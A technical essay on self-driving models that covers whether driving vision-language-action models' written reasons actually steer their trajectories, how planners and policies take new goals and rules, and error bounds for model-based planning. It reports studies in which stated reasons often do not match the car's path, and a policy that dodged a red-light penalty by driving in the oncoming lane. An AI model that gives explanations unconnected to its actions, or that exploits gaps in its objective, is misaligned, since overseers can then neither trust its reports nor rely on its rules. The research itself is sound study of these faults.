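To find out whether the words matter, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the written reasons of four driving models while leaving the images unchanged. In one edit they deleted the text. In another they had a language model rewrite the decision so that it was wrong, for example turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". They then measured how far the trajectory moved, and subtracted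 the change caused by a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. Three of the models drove through the same set of recorded events:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

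Removing AutoVLA's text moved its trajectory more than changing the text's meaning did, so the presence of some text mattered more than its content. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasons had almost no effect, while a wrong decision in the text moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average. The images may normally give the model all it needs, with the text influencing the trajectory mainly when it contradicts them. The wrong decision still had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

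The last column shows how often the trajectory ended on the side, left or right, that the model had announced. For both Alpamayo models, the result is close to chance. The measure is rough, since many of their announcements concern small movements around an obstacle, and a car that moves slightly right on a road bending left can still end up on the left. But Manalu and colleagues found clear mismatches when they inspected individual scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 was not, yet Alpamayo-1.5 did no better on direction.

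AutoVLA's results show that a text can help a passenger anticipate the car's path without being faithful. A passenger who reads that the car will go left will be right to expect it about nine times out of ten, but changing the stated decision barely changes the path. AutoVLA also receives a navigation instruction, which may well determine both the text and the path.

The researchers then edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had named as its reason. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the written reasons respond to the scene. But the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre that the text described.

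Other tests of Alpamayo-1.5 gave conflicting results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the model had the images or the car's past motion, and the paper calls the written reasoning "functionally decorative". According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the VLADriveBench benchmark, which tested models in the CARLA driving simulator, found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning does shape its actions, while that of ORION, another driving model, does not.

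Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. VLADriveBench checked whether the car's acceleration or braking matched its text, whereas the last column of the table concerns left and right. The text could influence speed more than steering. But that can't explain the result in *CausalDriveBench*, where the inserted reasons included braking and acceleration. The evidence for ORION is more consistent, since Manalu and colleagues also found that reversing its stated decision had no more effect than rewording it.

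Reasoning can improve driving without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator review 200 samples to compare the reasoning of Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often became closer to those of human drivers even where the reasoning was unchanged or worse. They then trained their own driving model with an extra reward for consistent reasoning. A second network, called Pinocchio, supplied this reward by checking whether the model's description fitted the scene, its reasons followed from the description, and its trajectory matched the reasons.

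With the extra reward, 61.4% of the model's answers were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only on trajectory accuracy. The average trajectory error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. A method similar to NVIDIA's reached 57.5%, so the gain over existing practice is about four percentage points. On 66 scenes with artificially added hazards, the new model recognised the hazard and responded for the stated reason in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 generated a plan to yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but doesn't establish it, because a model can write a fitting explanation and compute its trajectory without using that explanation.

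Planning can help explain a decision. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a system for tabletop robots that samples several action sequences, simulates their outcomes, and picks the one whose outcome best matches the robot's written plan. According to the paper, this comparison is harder in driving because the text refers to things in the scene ("yield to the cyclist") while the trajectory is only a list of points.

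Engineers can also look inside a reactive network. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers found planned routes in a network's internal activity and changed its moves by editing that activity. Engineers could run a similar test on a driving network by finding activity that signals a pedestrian about to step out, suppressing it, and checking whether the car still slows down. Without the suppression step, they would learn only that the information is present, not whether the network uses it. Attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network weighted most heavily, have a similar weakness. If a map highlights the van, the network might be about to slow down or to steer around it.

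### What an explanation is good for

Lou Tiancheng, co-founder and chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, wrote in KrASIA that engineers diagnosing a failure should be able to tell whether the car perceived the scene wrongly, formed the wrong intention, executed a good intention badly, or misjudged how others would respond. This is a company's view, and the article offers no data for it. Lou is also writing about world models as training systems and leaves open what kind of system should drive the car. His list is still useful for checking what a planner's record offers.

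Suppose the car hits a pedestrian who was visible beside the van. If the pedestrian is missing from the decoded map of the present scene, perception probably failed, unless the decoder made the mistake. If the map includes the pedestrian but the rollouts show them standing still, the prediction was wrong. If the rollouts show a collision and the car drove on, engineers should check the cost weights and the other candidate plans. If the chosen plan was to brake but the car did not slow down, the fault lies in execution. An explanation such as "keep speed because the road is clear" would not show whether perception or prediction had failed.

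Investigators can check only one of the rollouts against what happened, because the car carried out only one action. If a recorded rollout shows a swerve ending in a collision with an oncoming car, investigators can't tell from the crash whether the swerve would have ended that way.

A regulator would have far too many rollouts to read, since a car that chooses among ten candidates ten times a second produces 360,000 in an hour. Statistics would be more useful, such as how often a collision happened when the model predicted one for the chosen action. A regulator can compute such statistics for a planner because a rollout is a prediction that can be checked against later events. A single plan is less useful for anticipating what the car will do, because replanning can change everything after the first step.

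None of these studies directly compares rollouts with written reasons as explanations. Manalu and colleagues, Foutter and colleagues and *CausalDriveBench* test the faithfulness only of written reasons. Sun and colleagues illustrate RaWMPC's interpretability with example scenes, and Nachkov and colleagues conclude that their predictions make decisions easier to inspect, but neither paper reports testing whether people understand the car better. A direct comparison could give two groups of engineers the same failures, one group with rollouts and the other with written reasons, and count how many causes each group identifies correctly. To test anticipation separately, the same engineers could then predict what the car will do in new scenes.

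## Changing goals and rules without retraining

A self-driving car may get a new destination, a new traffic rule, or a passenger who is in a hurry. Engineers would like to adapt its driving to each of these without training its networks again. Such conditioning takes three forms:

- A *goal or route* is where the car should go, such as left at the next junction.
- A *rule or constraint* is something the car must or must not do on the way, such as keep out of the bus lane.
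- A *preference* is how the car should trade one aim against another, such as caution against speed.

Nachkov and colleagues call model-based methods "more amenable to conditioning", which could mean that people can state a condition easily or that the car will reliably meet it. A rule that an engineer can add in one line of code may still have little effect on how the car drives.

### Adding a term to the planner's objective

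A planner works out the cost of its candidates afresh at every decision, so an engineer can add a rule by adding a term to the cost:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}} + \lambda V$$

Here $V$ measures how badly the predicted future breaks the rule, and $\lambda$ is the rule's weight. The world model stays the same, since how traffic moves doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the car. The new term affects the next decision, just as the higher collision weight did beside the van. That weight expressed a preference, and a goal can be expressed in the same way, with a term for the distance to the destination.

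Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, tested this idea in the CARLA simulator. They first trained a network on 25 hours of driving by an expert, which in this case was the simulator's own autopilot. Given an observation $\phi$, the network computes a probability density $q(s \mid \phi)$, which is high if the expert would be likely to drive the trajectory $s$. A trajectory consists of 40 positions over four seconds. While driving, the car looks for the trajectory

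$$s^* = \arg\max_s \;\big[\log q(s \mid \phi) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid s, \phi)\big]$$

The first part favours trajectories that resemble the expert's driving. The second part, the goal likelihood, favours trajectories that achieve the goal $\mathcal{G}$, which can be a point, a stretch of road or a region. The network is trained without the goal.

An operator can also supply a cost $c$ for each position, and the second part then becomes minus the sum of the costs. The size of the costs determines how far the planner will depart from normal driving to follow the operator's wishes. If hitting a pothole has a cost of 5, the planner will detour around it as long as driving straight on is no more than about 150 times ($e^5$) as likely under the model as the detour.

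The test used potholes, which the expert had never avoided, and the car received a map of their positions only after training. In the town where the expert had driven, the car hit 177 of 230 potholes without the map and 10 with it. In a new town, it hit 82 of 154 without the map and 35 with it. The car avoided potholes by driving closer to the centre line, and it spent 1.53% of its time in the wrong lane in both towns, up from 0% in the familiar town and 0.41% in the new one. The share of trips completed without a collision fell from 100% to 90% in the familiar town and to 70% in the new one. With only ten trips per town, these drops could be chance. Although the rule was equally easy to state in both towns, the car followed it much less well in the new one.

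The learned part of the objective also protects the car against bad instructions. When Rhinehart and colleagues placed every route point on the wrong side of the road and weakened the goal term, the car still completed all its trips in the familiar town and spent only 0.34% of the time in the wrong lane. In the new town, it completed 70% of its trips. The learned score can also be used to detect bad goals. In a separate test, a threshold on this score flagged 97.5% of the goals that lay off the road, and 90.2% of the goals it flagged were actually off the road.

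This planner has no world model in the sense used so far. It forecasts only the car's own path, not how pedestrians or other drivers will move. It is flexible because the car optimises an explicit objective as it drives. To follow a rule about something that moves, the planner must also forecast other road users.

### Giving a policy the condition as an input

A reactive policy can also take the condition $c$ as an extra input, so that the network computes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ instead of $\pi(a \mid s)$. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla et al., 2017) introduced an early version for driving. Such a network learns from an expert's driving and the navigation command in force at each moment. *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning* (Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed, 2024) describes the usual design, which has a specialised branch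 for each command. The commands in the CARLA versions are turn left, turn right, go straight and follow the lane. A route planner or a person picks the command, and the corresponding branch drives.

Such a car follows directions without any search, but only the four it learned. It has no branch for "park behind the red car", and an operator can't add one while the car drives.

More detailed conditions can improve a reactive policy dramatically. Nachkov and colleagues trained a policy without route information, one with the direction to head in, and one with the last position that the human driver reached in the recording. With a single attempt at each recorded scene, the results were:

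| Route information | Average distance from the human's track | Scenes with a collision | Scenes in which the car left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 m | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Heading | 1.75 m | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Last recorded position | 0.60 m | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The result in the last row is inflated because the final position nearly gives away the answer. The recordings last nine seconds, and the score measures how closely the car follows the human driver. Suppose the human stopped for a pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van. The final position is then just short of the van, so the policy has the information to stop there from the start, before anyone could have seen the pedestrian. A final position 80 metres down the road shows that nothing stopped the human. A real navigation system can specify which street the car should take, but not where the car will be in nine seconds.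 Nachkov and colleagues acknowledge that more conditioning brings the task closer to following a given trajectory.

The heading also comes from the recorded future, but it reveals less because it helps with steering and not with speed, and a navigation system could supply something similar. The improvement from 2.32 to 1.75 metres is therefore better evidence that a reactive policy can use a route. Planning helped far less in the same study. When the planner had the last position, comparing twelve imagined trajectories instead of generating one reduced its error by half a centimetre.

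Preferences can be inputs as well. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe a reactive policy that Apple trained in a simulator called Gigaflow, in which copies of the policy control all the traffic. The reward is a mixture of several terms, which in simplified form is

$$r_w = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

The terms $r_i$ cover reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights $w_i$, which the network receives as inputs. To get a high reward, the network has to learn how a driver with any given set of weights should act. After training, an operator can make the car more cautious by raising the weight for collisions, without retraining or search. The planner therefore has no advantage in principle for preferences like this.

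However, the operator can only adjust terms that were in the reward during training, and the policy may not respond to every adjustment. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy of the same type, about a tenth the size, on a map of Tartu in Estonia. It followed some settings very closely. For example, one setting moves the preferred position up to 30 centimetres to either side of the lane's centre. The cars drove almost exactly where it placed them, except near the right-hand limit, probably because the edge of the road got in the way.

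By contrast, cars with a very low weight on the penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no difference. Avoiding collisions also depended on the other driver. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although fewer than one in five pairs of cars included such a driver. When one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference.

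A high weight also does not make up for a badly written rule. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy in CARLA with all the weights at their maximum, and it still ran red lights. Of the 110 violations they inspected, about 84% occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define the offence differently. In the other 16%, the car avoided the red stop line by driving in the oncoming lane, where crossing carried no penalty. A planner with the same red-light term would have had the same loophole, but its engineers could have closed it by rewriting the term, whereas the policy has to be retrained.

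Some rules are hard to write down, whether the car plans or reacts. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line, so this rule cannot yet be included in a reward or a planner's cost. They also found that a network may not use information it receives. Their policy receives stop lines as input, but its reward had no term for them. In 63 test scenes in which two cars approached a junction or roundabout, removing the lines from the input changed which car yielded in only one scene.

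### Guiding a diffusion model

*Diffusion planners* lie between these designs. They generate a trajectory with a trained network, as a policy does, but they accept new objectives while the car drives. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Diffusion Planner. During training, its network learns to recover recorded trajectories from copies with random noise added. On the road, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce an eight-second trajectory for the car and, at the same time, predictions for the neighbouring vehicles.

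To guide this process, an engineer writes an energy function $E(x)$, which is high for trajectories $x$ that break a rule. The aim is to draw trajectories from a new distribution

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{-E(x)}$$

where $q$ is the distribution that the network learned from human driving. Taking logarithms gives $\log q(x) - E(x)$, which has the same form as the objective in Deep Imitative Models. The main difference is that Rhinehart and colleagues look for the best trajectory, while a diffusion model draws a sample.

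At each step, the network guesses what the finished trajectory will look like. The program computes the energy of this guess, and the direction in which the noisy trajectory would have to change to lower it. The next step then combines two pulls, one towards realistic driving and one towards lower energy:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) \approx \nabla \log q_t(x_t) - \nabla E\big(\mu(x_t)\big)$$

Here, $x_t$ is the noisy trajectory and $\mu(x_t)$ is the network's guess. The energy has to vary smoothly, as the collision estimate in DSS does. The result is approximate because the early guesses come from trajectories that are still mostly noise.

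Guidance changes how likely the model is to choose each behavior it already produces. Suppose the model passes a cyclist closely in 90% of its samples and widely in 10%. If a close pass has an energy of 5 and a wide one has 0, perfect guidance raises the share of wide passes to 94%. But if only 0.1% of the original samples were wide passes, the same energies would raise their share to just 13%. This matters in practice because Zheng and colleagues report that learned planners, including theirs, have trouble with large sideways movements, which they attribute to training data that consists mostly of driving straight ahead.

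The paper illustrates guidance with selected scenes. In one, the car was given a target speed of 10 to 14 metres per second and came close to that range. In another, the researchers added only an energy term for avoiding collisions, and the car avoided a vehicle approaching from behind by leaving the road, which that term did not penalise. When they added a second term for staying on the road, the car did so and still avoided the vehicle.

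Whether this counts as planning depends on the guidance. Without guidance, the network is a policy that outputs a trajectory. With collision guidance, the car changes its trajectory based on where it predicts its neighbours will be, which is close to what a planner does.

### A new law about cyclists

A new law might require drivers to leave two metres when they pass a cyclist. In this example, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the metre next to the kerb, and the car is two metres wide. If the car stays in its lane, it can leave at most half a metre. To obey the law, it has to drive 1.5 metres into the oncoming lane or stay behind the cyclist.

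For a planner, engineers can add the short term $V = \sum_k \max(0,\, 2 - d_k)$ whenever the car is passing a cyclist, where $d_k$ is the predicted gap at step $k$. Other parts of the system may also need to change. RaWMPC doesn't predict clearance, so passing at half a metre isn't penalised if the model predicts no collision. Its engineers would have to calculate the gap from the decoded map or train another decoder. They would also have to check that the proposal network, which was trained with the old cost function, generates wide passes.

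Deep Imitative Models would need a separate forecast of the cyclist's movement, because a cost map that works for a pothole would soon be out of date for a moving bicycle. If the expert driver seldom crossed the centre line, the model would also assign a low probability to a lawful crossing, and the check for bad goals might reject it.

Stating the law in Diffusion Planner takes little work. The collision energy already pushes the car away from neighbours closer than a set distance, and the network's input includes each neighbour's category, so engineers could set that distance to two metres for cyclists. The sideways movement is the difficult part.

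A reactive policy with four navigation commands cannot take an instruction to keep two metres from cyclists, so its developers would need new demonstrations. The Gigaflow policy has a reward term for collisions but none for clearance. The closest setting in the Tartu policy shifts the car by up to 30 centimetres, whether or not a cyclist is there. If developers had expected clearance laws, they could have given each simulated driver a random required clearance between zero and three metres, and an operator could then enter two metres.

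A planner can still break the law after engineers add the term, because the scorer weighs the term against progress. Suppose the oncoming lane is full, the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second, and the car could drive at 10. The scorer gives one point per metre of progress and takes off 20 points for each metre of missing clearance, counted once per pass. Passing at half a metre loses 30 points. Over a three-second horizon, passing gains only 15 points of progress, so the car waits. Over ten seconds it gains 50, so a planner with the same weight passes the cyclist at half a metre.

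A much higher weight would prevent this, but the car might then follow a cyclist for several kilometres. If the clearance is a hard limit, the car has no permitted action when a cyclist rides up beside it at a traffic light. Someone also has to decide whether the car may cross the centre line to obey the clearance law.

Training a policy both to follow the human's track and to avoid collisions does not remove the conflict between these aims. Nachkov and colleagues added a small collision penalty when training their reactive policy and found that the penalty sometimes pulled the car away from the human's track. The share of time steps with a collision fell from 1.46% to 1.39%, and the average distance from the track rose by two centimetres.

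None of these systems can follow the law without recognising cyclists. Sisask and colleagues leave the type of each object out of their network's input because the perception system on their real car can't tell pedestrians from vehicles, though the network can try to infer the type from size and speed. A planner that relied on the same perception would lack the same information, however carefully engineers wrote the new term. Similarly, a planner that Rhinehart and colleagues built for comparison couldn't perceive lanes. It used a learned model of the car's motion and a hand-written cost for coming near obstacles, and in the new town with other traffic it spent 20.6% of its time in the wrong lane.

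Errors in position matter even when the car recognises the cyclist. If the predicted gap is right on average with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, a car that aims for exactly two metres will leave less than that half the time. To leave at least two metres in 97.5% of passes, it has to aim for about 2.6 metres, which takes it further into the oncoming lane. A search may make this worse by favouring candidates whose gap the model overestimates.

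Cyclists can also move in ways the model does not predict, for example by swerving around a drain cover. According to *SHRED* (2026), which describes a simulator with separate motion, rewards and goals for each type of road user, cyclists and pedestrians in Gigaflow move by the same equations as vehicles. A policy trained with such cyclists may respond poorly to real ones, and a clearance setting wouldn't correct that.

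Retraining may be less of an obstacle than the argument for planning assumes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, at less than $5 per million kilometres. At that rate, training a new policy with a clearance term would cost less than $8,000. Engineers could add the term to a planner the same afternoon, but they would need to test either car before letting it pass real cyclists, since the car that left the road under collision guidance had also received only one reasonable new instruction.

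## What the promise to maximise reward amounts to

When the car beside the van compares keeping its speed with braking, it takes the option with the better estimated result. The guarantee that Nachkov and colleagues attribute to planning follows from this rule alone. If $A$ is the set of candidates and $\hat Q(a)$ is the return that the model and scorer predict for candidate $a$, the planner picks

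$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in A} \hat Q(a)$$

so no other candidate in $A$ has a higher estimate. This would still be true if the model produced random numbers. It also covers only the candidates that the planner examined. A planner that averages several candidates, as MPPI does, lacks even this guarantee.

To conclude that the car takes the best action in the world, one needs four more premises:

- *Accurate model*: the predictions are good enough to rank the candidates correctly.
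- *Correct objective*: the scorer prefers the outcomes that people would prefer.
- *Sufficient horizon*: nothing that would change the choice happens after the last predicted step.
- *Thorough search*: the best action is among the candidates.

The planner in *Dream to Drive* shows that a guarantee to maximise reward can achieve little when the search is narrow. All its candidate trajectories come from its own confident policy. When the policy was given the heading, choosing among eight imagined trajectories instead of generating one reduced the car's average distance from the human's track, 1.81 metres, by only 3 millimetres.

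The planner looks only one step ahead. Nachkov and colleagues justify this by arguing that the path closest to the human's track overall is also the closest on every part of the way, so the planner can be greedy. This argument holds if the car can match the track exactly, but not in general. A car that has fallen behind could accelerate hard to close the gap at the next step and then overshoot.

### An error bound in three lines

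Suppose the model and scorer are wrong, but never by more than $e$ on any candidate. Let $Q(a)$ be the true expected return of candidate $a$, and let $a^*$ be the candidate for which it is highest. Then

$$\begin{aligned} Q(a^*) &\le \hat Q(a^*) + e \\ &\le \hat Q(\hat a) + e \\ &\le Q(\hat a) + 2e \end{aligned}$$

The top and bottom lines use the limit on the error, and the middle line holds because the planner chose the candidate with the highest estimate. The chosen action's reward is therefore at most $2e$ below the best candidate's. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove a version of this and show that the planner chooses the best candidate if the rewards of the top two differ by more than $2e$. Their paper is about software agents that choose between computer programs, but the proof doesn't depend on what the candidates are.

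In the first van example, holding speed was worth 0.65 and slowing down 0.70. The gap is 0.05, so errors below 0.025 could not have changed the choice. The model trained on too few hidden pedestrians valued holding speed at 0.81, an error of 0.16. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.32, while the car lost 0.05.

The bound is often pessimistic because errors that all candidates share cancel out. If a model overrates every option by 0.16, the car makes the same choices as it would with a perfect model. But $e$ has to cover every candidate, so a single badly overrated swerve makes it large, and a search for high estimates tends to find such candidates.

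The same reasoning applies when a planner tries to improve on a trained policy. If the policy's own proposal $a_0$ is among the candidates, then

$$Q(\hat a) - Q(a_0) \;\ge\; \big[\hat Q(\hat a) - \hat Q(a_0)\big] - 2e$$

A predicted improvement is certain to be real only if it is larger than $2e$. If it is smaller, planning may make the driving worse. A cautious designer who knew $e$ could let the car depart from the policy's proposal only when the predicted gain is above this threshold.

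### How errors at each step add up

A world model usually learns to predict the next step, while $e$ is an error in the return over many steps. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, relates the error in these one-step predictions to $e$. In the lemma, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

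Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the classical form as

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V$ is a policy's expected return in reality and $\hat V$ is its return in the model. The model's reward predictions are off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its next-state probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_T$ in *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states.

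Suppose the rewards are exact and $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01. The model then puts at most half a percentage point of probability on the wrong outcomes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lemma bounds the error at 49.5 out of 100.

Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is too loose, because it lets the misplaced probability add up to more than 100%. They replace it with

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

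which gives 33.1 for the same inputs. Nobody can improve on this without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case in which the error is exactly this large. Translated to driving, the car earns one point at every step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. According to the model it never crashes, so the predicted return is 100. In reality it crashes with a probability of 0.5% at each step, and the true return is 66.9.

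Both bounds get weaker quickly as the future counts for more. With $\epsilon_T = 0.01$ and exact rewards, they are:

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Classical bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

In the last row, the classical bound is useless because it exceeds the highest possible return. Even under the better bound, the estimate could be wrong by up to 83% of that maximum.

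The loss from acting on the model can be twice the error in value. Lobel and Parr derive this by applying essentially the same three lines as above to whole policies instead of single candidates. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same argument for a policy that is optimal in a wrong simulator.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in predicted rewards do much less damage. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward prediction error $\epsilon_R$ of 0.01 adds only 1 to the classical bound. But $\epsilon_R$ measures only how well the model predicts the reward that engineers specified, not whether they specified the right one.

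L1 distance is also a poor measure of how dangerous an error is on the road. Missing a 0.5% chance of a crash at each step adds little to the L1 distance, but at ten decisions a second it means missing a crash every 20 seconds on average, which any engineer would notice. A harmless error can have the largest possible L1 distance, which is 2. Suppose a model predicts one exact position for the car and is off by 17 centimetres, the average error that Nachkov and colleagues measured half a second ahead. The predicted and real states then don't overlap at all, and Lobel and Parr's bound allows an error of 99 out of 100, even on an empty road. Under some related results, a prediction close to the real state counts as a small error, but these results require the dynamics to vary smoothly, and a collision is an abrupt change.

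The lemma also requires accuracy in every state and for every action. The survey gives a second version with a term for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the training data. Human drivers seldom swerve onto the pavement, so recordings of their driving show little about what happens when a car does. Sun and colleagues try to fill this gap by training RaWMPC's world model in a simulator on actions that it rates as risky.

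A model can even fit its training data as well as possible and still rank the candidates wrongly. Lee and colleagues prove this with an artificial example. Each of two candidates produces one bit that determines the reward and ten that are irrelevant. The reward bit is 1 with probability 0.8 for the good candidate and 0.3 for the bad one. Each irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.1 for the good candidate and 0.9 for the bad one. The model has only one number per candidate to describe all eleven bits. Its best fit is about 0.16 for the good candidate and 0.85 for the bad one, so a planner that relies on it always chooses the bad one.

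Real driving models are far more flexible, but the same pressure exists when a network learns to predict whole camera images. A pedestrian's leg behind a bumper takes up very few pixels, so the network can reduce its training error much more by predicting the buildings accurately.

### Looking further ahead

The planner can avoid predicting the distant future if it adds a *value function*, a learned estimate of the return from a given state onwards, at the end of each rollout. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound how far such a planner falls short of the best possible policy:

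$$J^* - J_H \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[\,C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \epsilon_v\Big]$$

$$C = \epsilon_m\Big[\,H\gamma^H\, V_{\max} \;+\; R_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} k\,\gamma^k\Big]$$

$J^*$ is the return of the best policy, and $J_H$ is the planner's return with a horizon of $H$ steps. The value function's largest error is $\epsilon_v$, and $\epsilon_p$ is how far the search falls short of the plan that scores highest under the model. $C$ is the part due to the model. It depends on the highest reward per step, $R_{\max}$; the value function's highest possible estimate, $V_{\max}$; and the model's error per step, $\epsilon_m$, measured as half the L1 distance.

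A longer horizon reduces the effect of errors in the value function. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies $\epsilon_v$ by 198 when the planner looks one step ahead, by 19 for ten steps and by 3 for fifty. But the model's errors accumulate within each rollout. With the same model error as before ($\epsilon_m = 0.005$), $C$ is 0.5 for one step, 4.7 for ten and 19.6 for fifty.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking ahead helps when the value function is worse than the model. They compare the planner with a greedy policy that looks only one step ahead but predicts that step perfectly. Their experiments with simulated robots fit this conclusion.

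A short horizon does not necessarily protect a car from a bad model, because after a single wrong prediction the value function may already give a high value to a state the car will never reach. The factor in front of the brackets shrinks as $H$ grows. If the value function can be as high as the highest possible return, this exactly cancels the growth of $C$. The model's error then contributes $2\gamma\epsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound at every horizon, or 99 points out of 100 in this example. This is twice the 49.5 from the simulation lemma, in line with the $2e$ bound.

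A planner without a value function effectively assigns zero value to everything after its horizon. RaWMPC does this because its cost function stops at the tenth step. In the bound, $\epsilon_v$ is then as large as the best return possible after the horizon. Lengthening the horizon helps, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with it, so $\epsilon_p$ is likely to rise unless the planner gets more time to search.

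### A wrong forecast and a wrong weight

The three-step example beside the van shows how an inaccurate model and a bad objective lead to the same mistake. If $p$ is the predicted probability of a collision in the third step, keeping speed has a cost of $-8 + 7.5p$ and braking has a cost of $-4.7$, so braking has the lower cost when $p$ is above 44%.

Suppose the true probability is 0.60 and the model estimates 0.30. The estimated cost of keeping speed is then −5.75, which is lower than −4.7, so the car drives on. The true cost is −3.5, which is 1.2 points worse than the alternative by the car's own scorer. The estimate was off by 2.25, so the $2e$ bound allows a loss of up to 4.5. The planner still kept the guarantee, because it chose the candidate with the lowest estimated cost.

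Now suppose the model is perfect and the true probability is 0.40, just below the threshold. The car again drives on, even though the forecast is correct, because the scorer gives a few metres of progress more weight than a 40% risk of hitting a pedestrian. A better world model would only make the car act on that weighting more reliably.

More training data may repair the forecast, but people have to change the weight. For a general collision weight $\lambda$, the same calculation gives a threshold of

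$$p > \frac{15}{\lambda} - 0.06$$

With a weight of 60 instead of 30, the car brakes above 19%. To make it brake above 5%, engineers would need a weight of about 136.

A higher weight can also hide a model error. At a weight of 60, the car brakes even with the mistaken estimate of 0.30. But when the model overestimates risk, a higher weight can make the car brake unnecessarily. About half of RaWMPC's warnings of pedestrian collisions were false, and a car with a very low braking threshold would brake for many of them.

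Engineers can tell the two faults apart if they have enough recorded decisions. If the chosen plans had a predicted risk of 40% and about 40% of them led to a collision or near miss of the predicted kind, the model was accurate and the fault is in the objective. If 60% did, the model underestimated the risk. Engineers still cannot determine from these records how much risk the car should accept.

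### What theory offers reactive policies

Results about reactive policies usually concern the real return, which makes them more ambitious than a statement about an estimate. They also need assumptions.

The classical result is about a policy that imitates an expert. Suppose it chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, the total cost over $T$ steps satisfies

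$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square appears because one mistake can take the car into situations that the expert never met, where it may go on making mistakes until the end. With ten decisions a second and one mistake per thousand decisions, the extra cost over ten seconds is at most 10 out of a possible 100. Over 100 seconds, it can be the full 1,000, and the guarantee is empty. In some problems, the cost really does grow this fast.

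Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The trained policy drives, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the policy has learned from its own mistakes, and the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon + \text{constant}$$

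Here $\epsilon$ measures mistakes in the situations that the policies themselves reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 2, the extra cost over 100 seconds is 2 plus the constant, instead of 1,000. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in a racing game, where mistakes do little harm. On a road, a driver who drifts slightly can recover, so $u$ is small. But if a car doesn't brake for a pedestrian until a collision is unavoidable, even a perfect expert can't undo the mistake. In that case $u$ may grow with $T$, which would make the improvement smallest where safety matters most.

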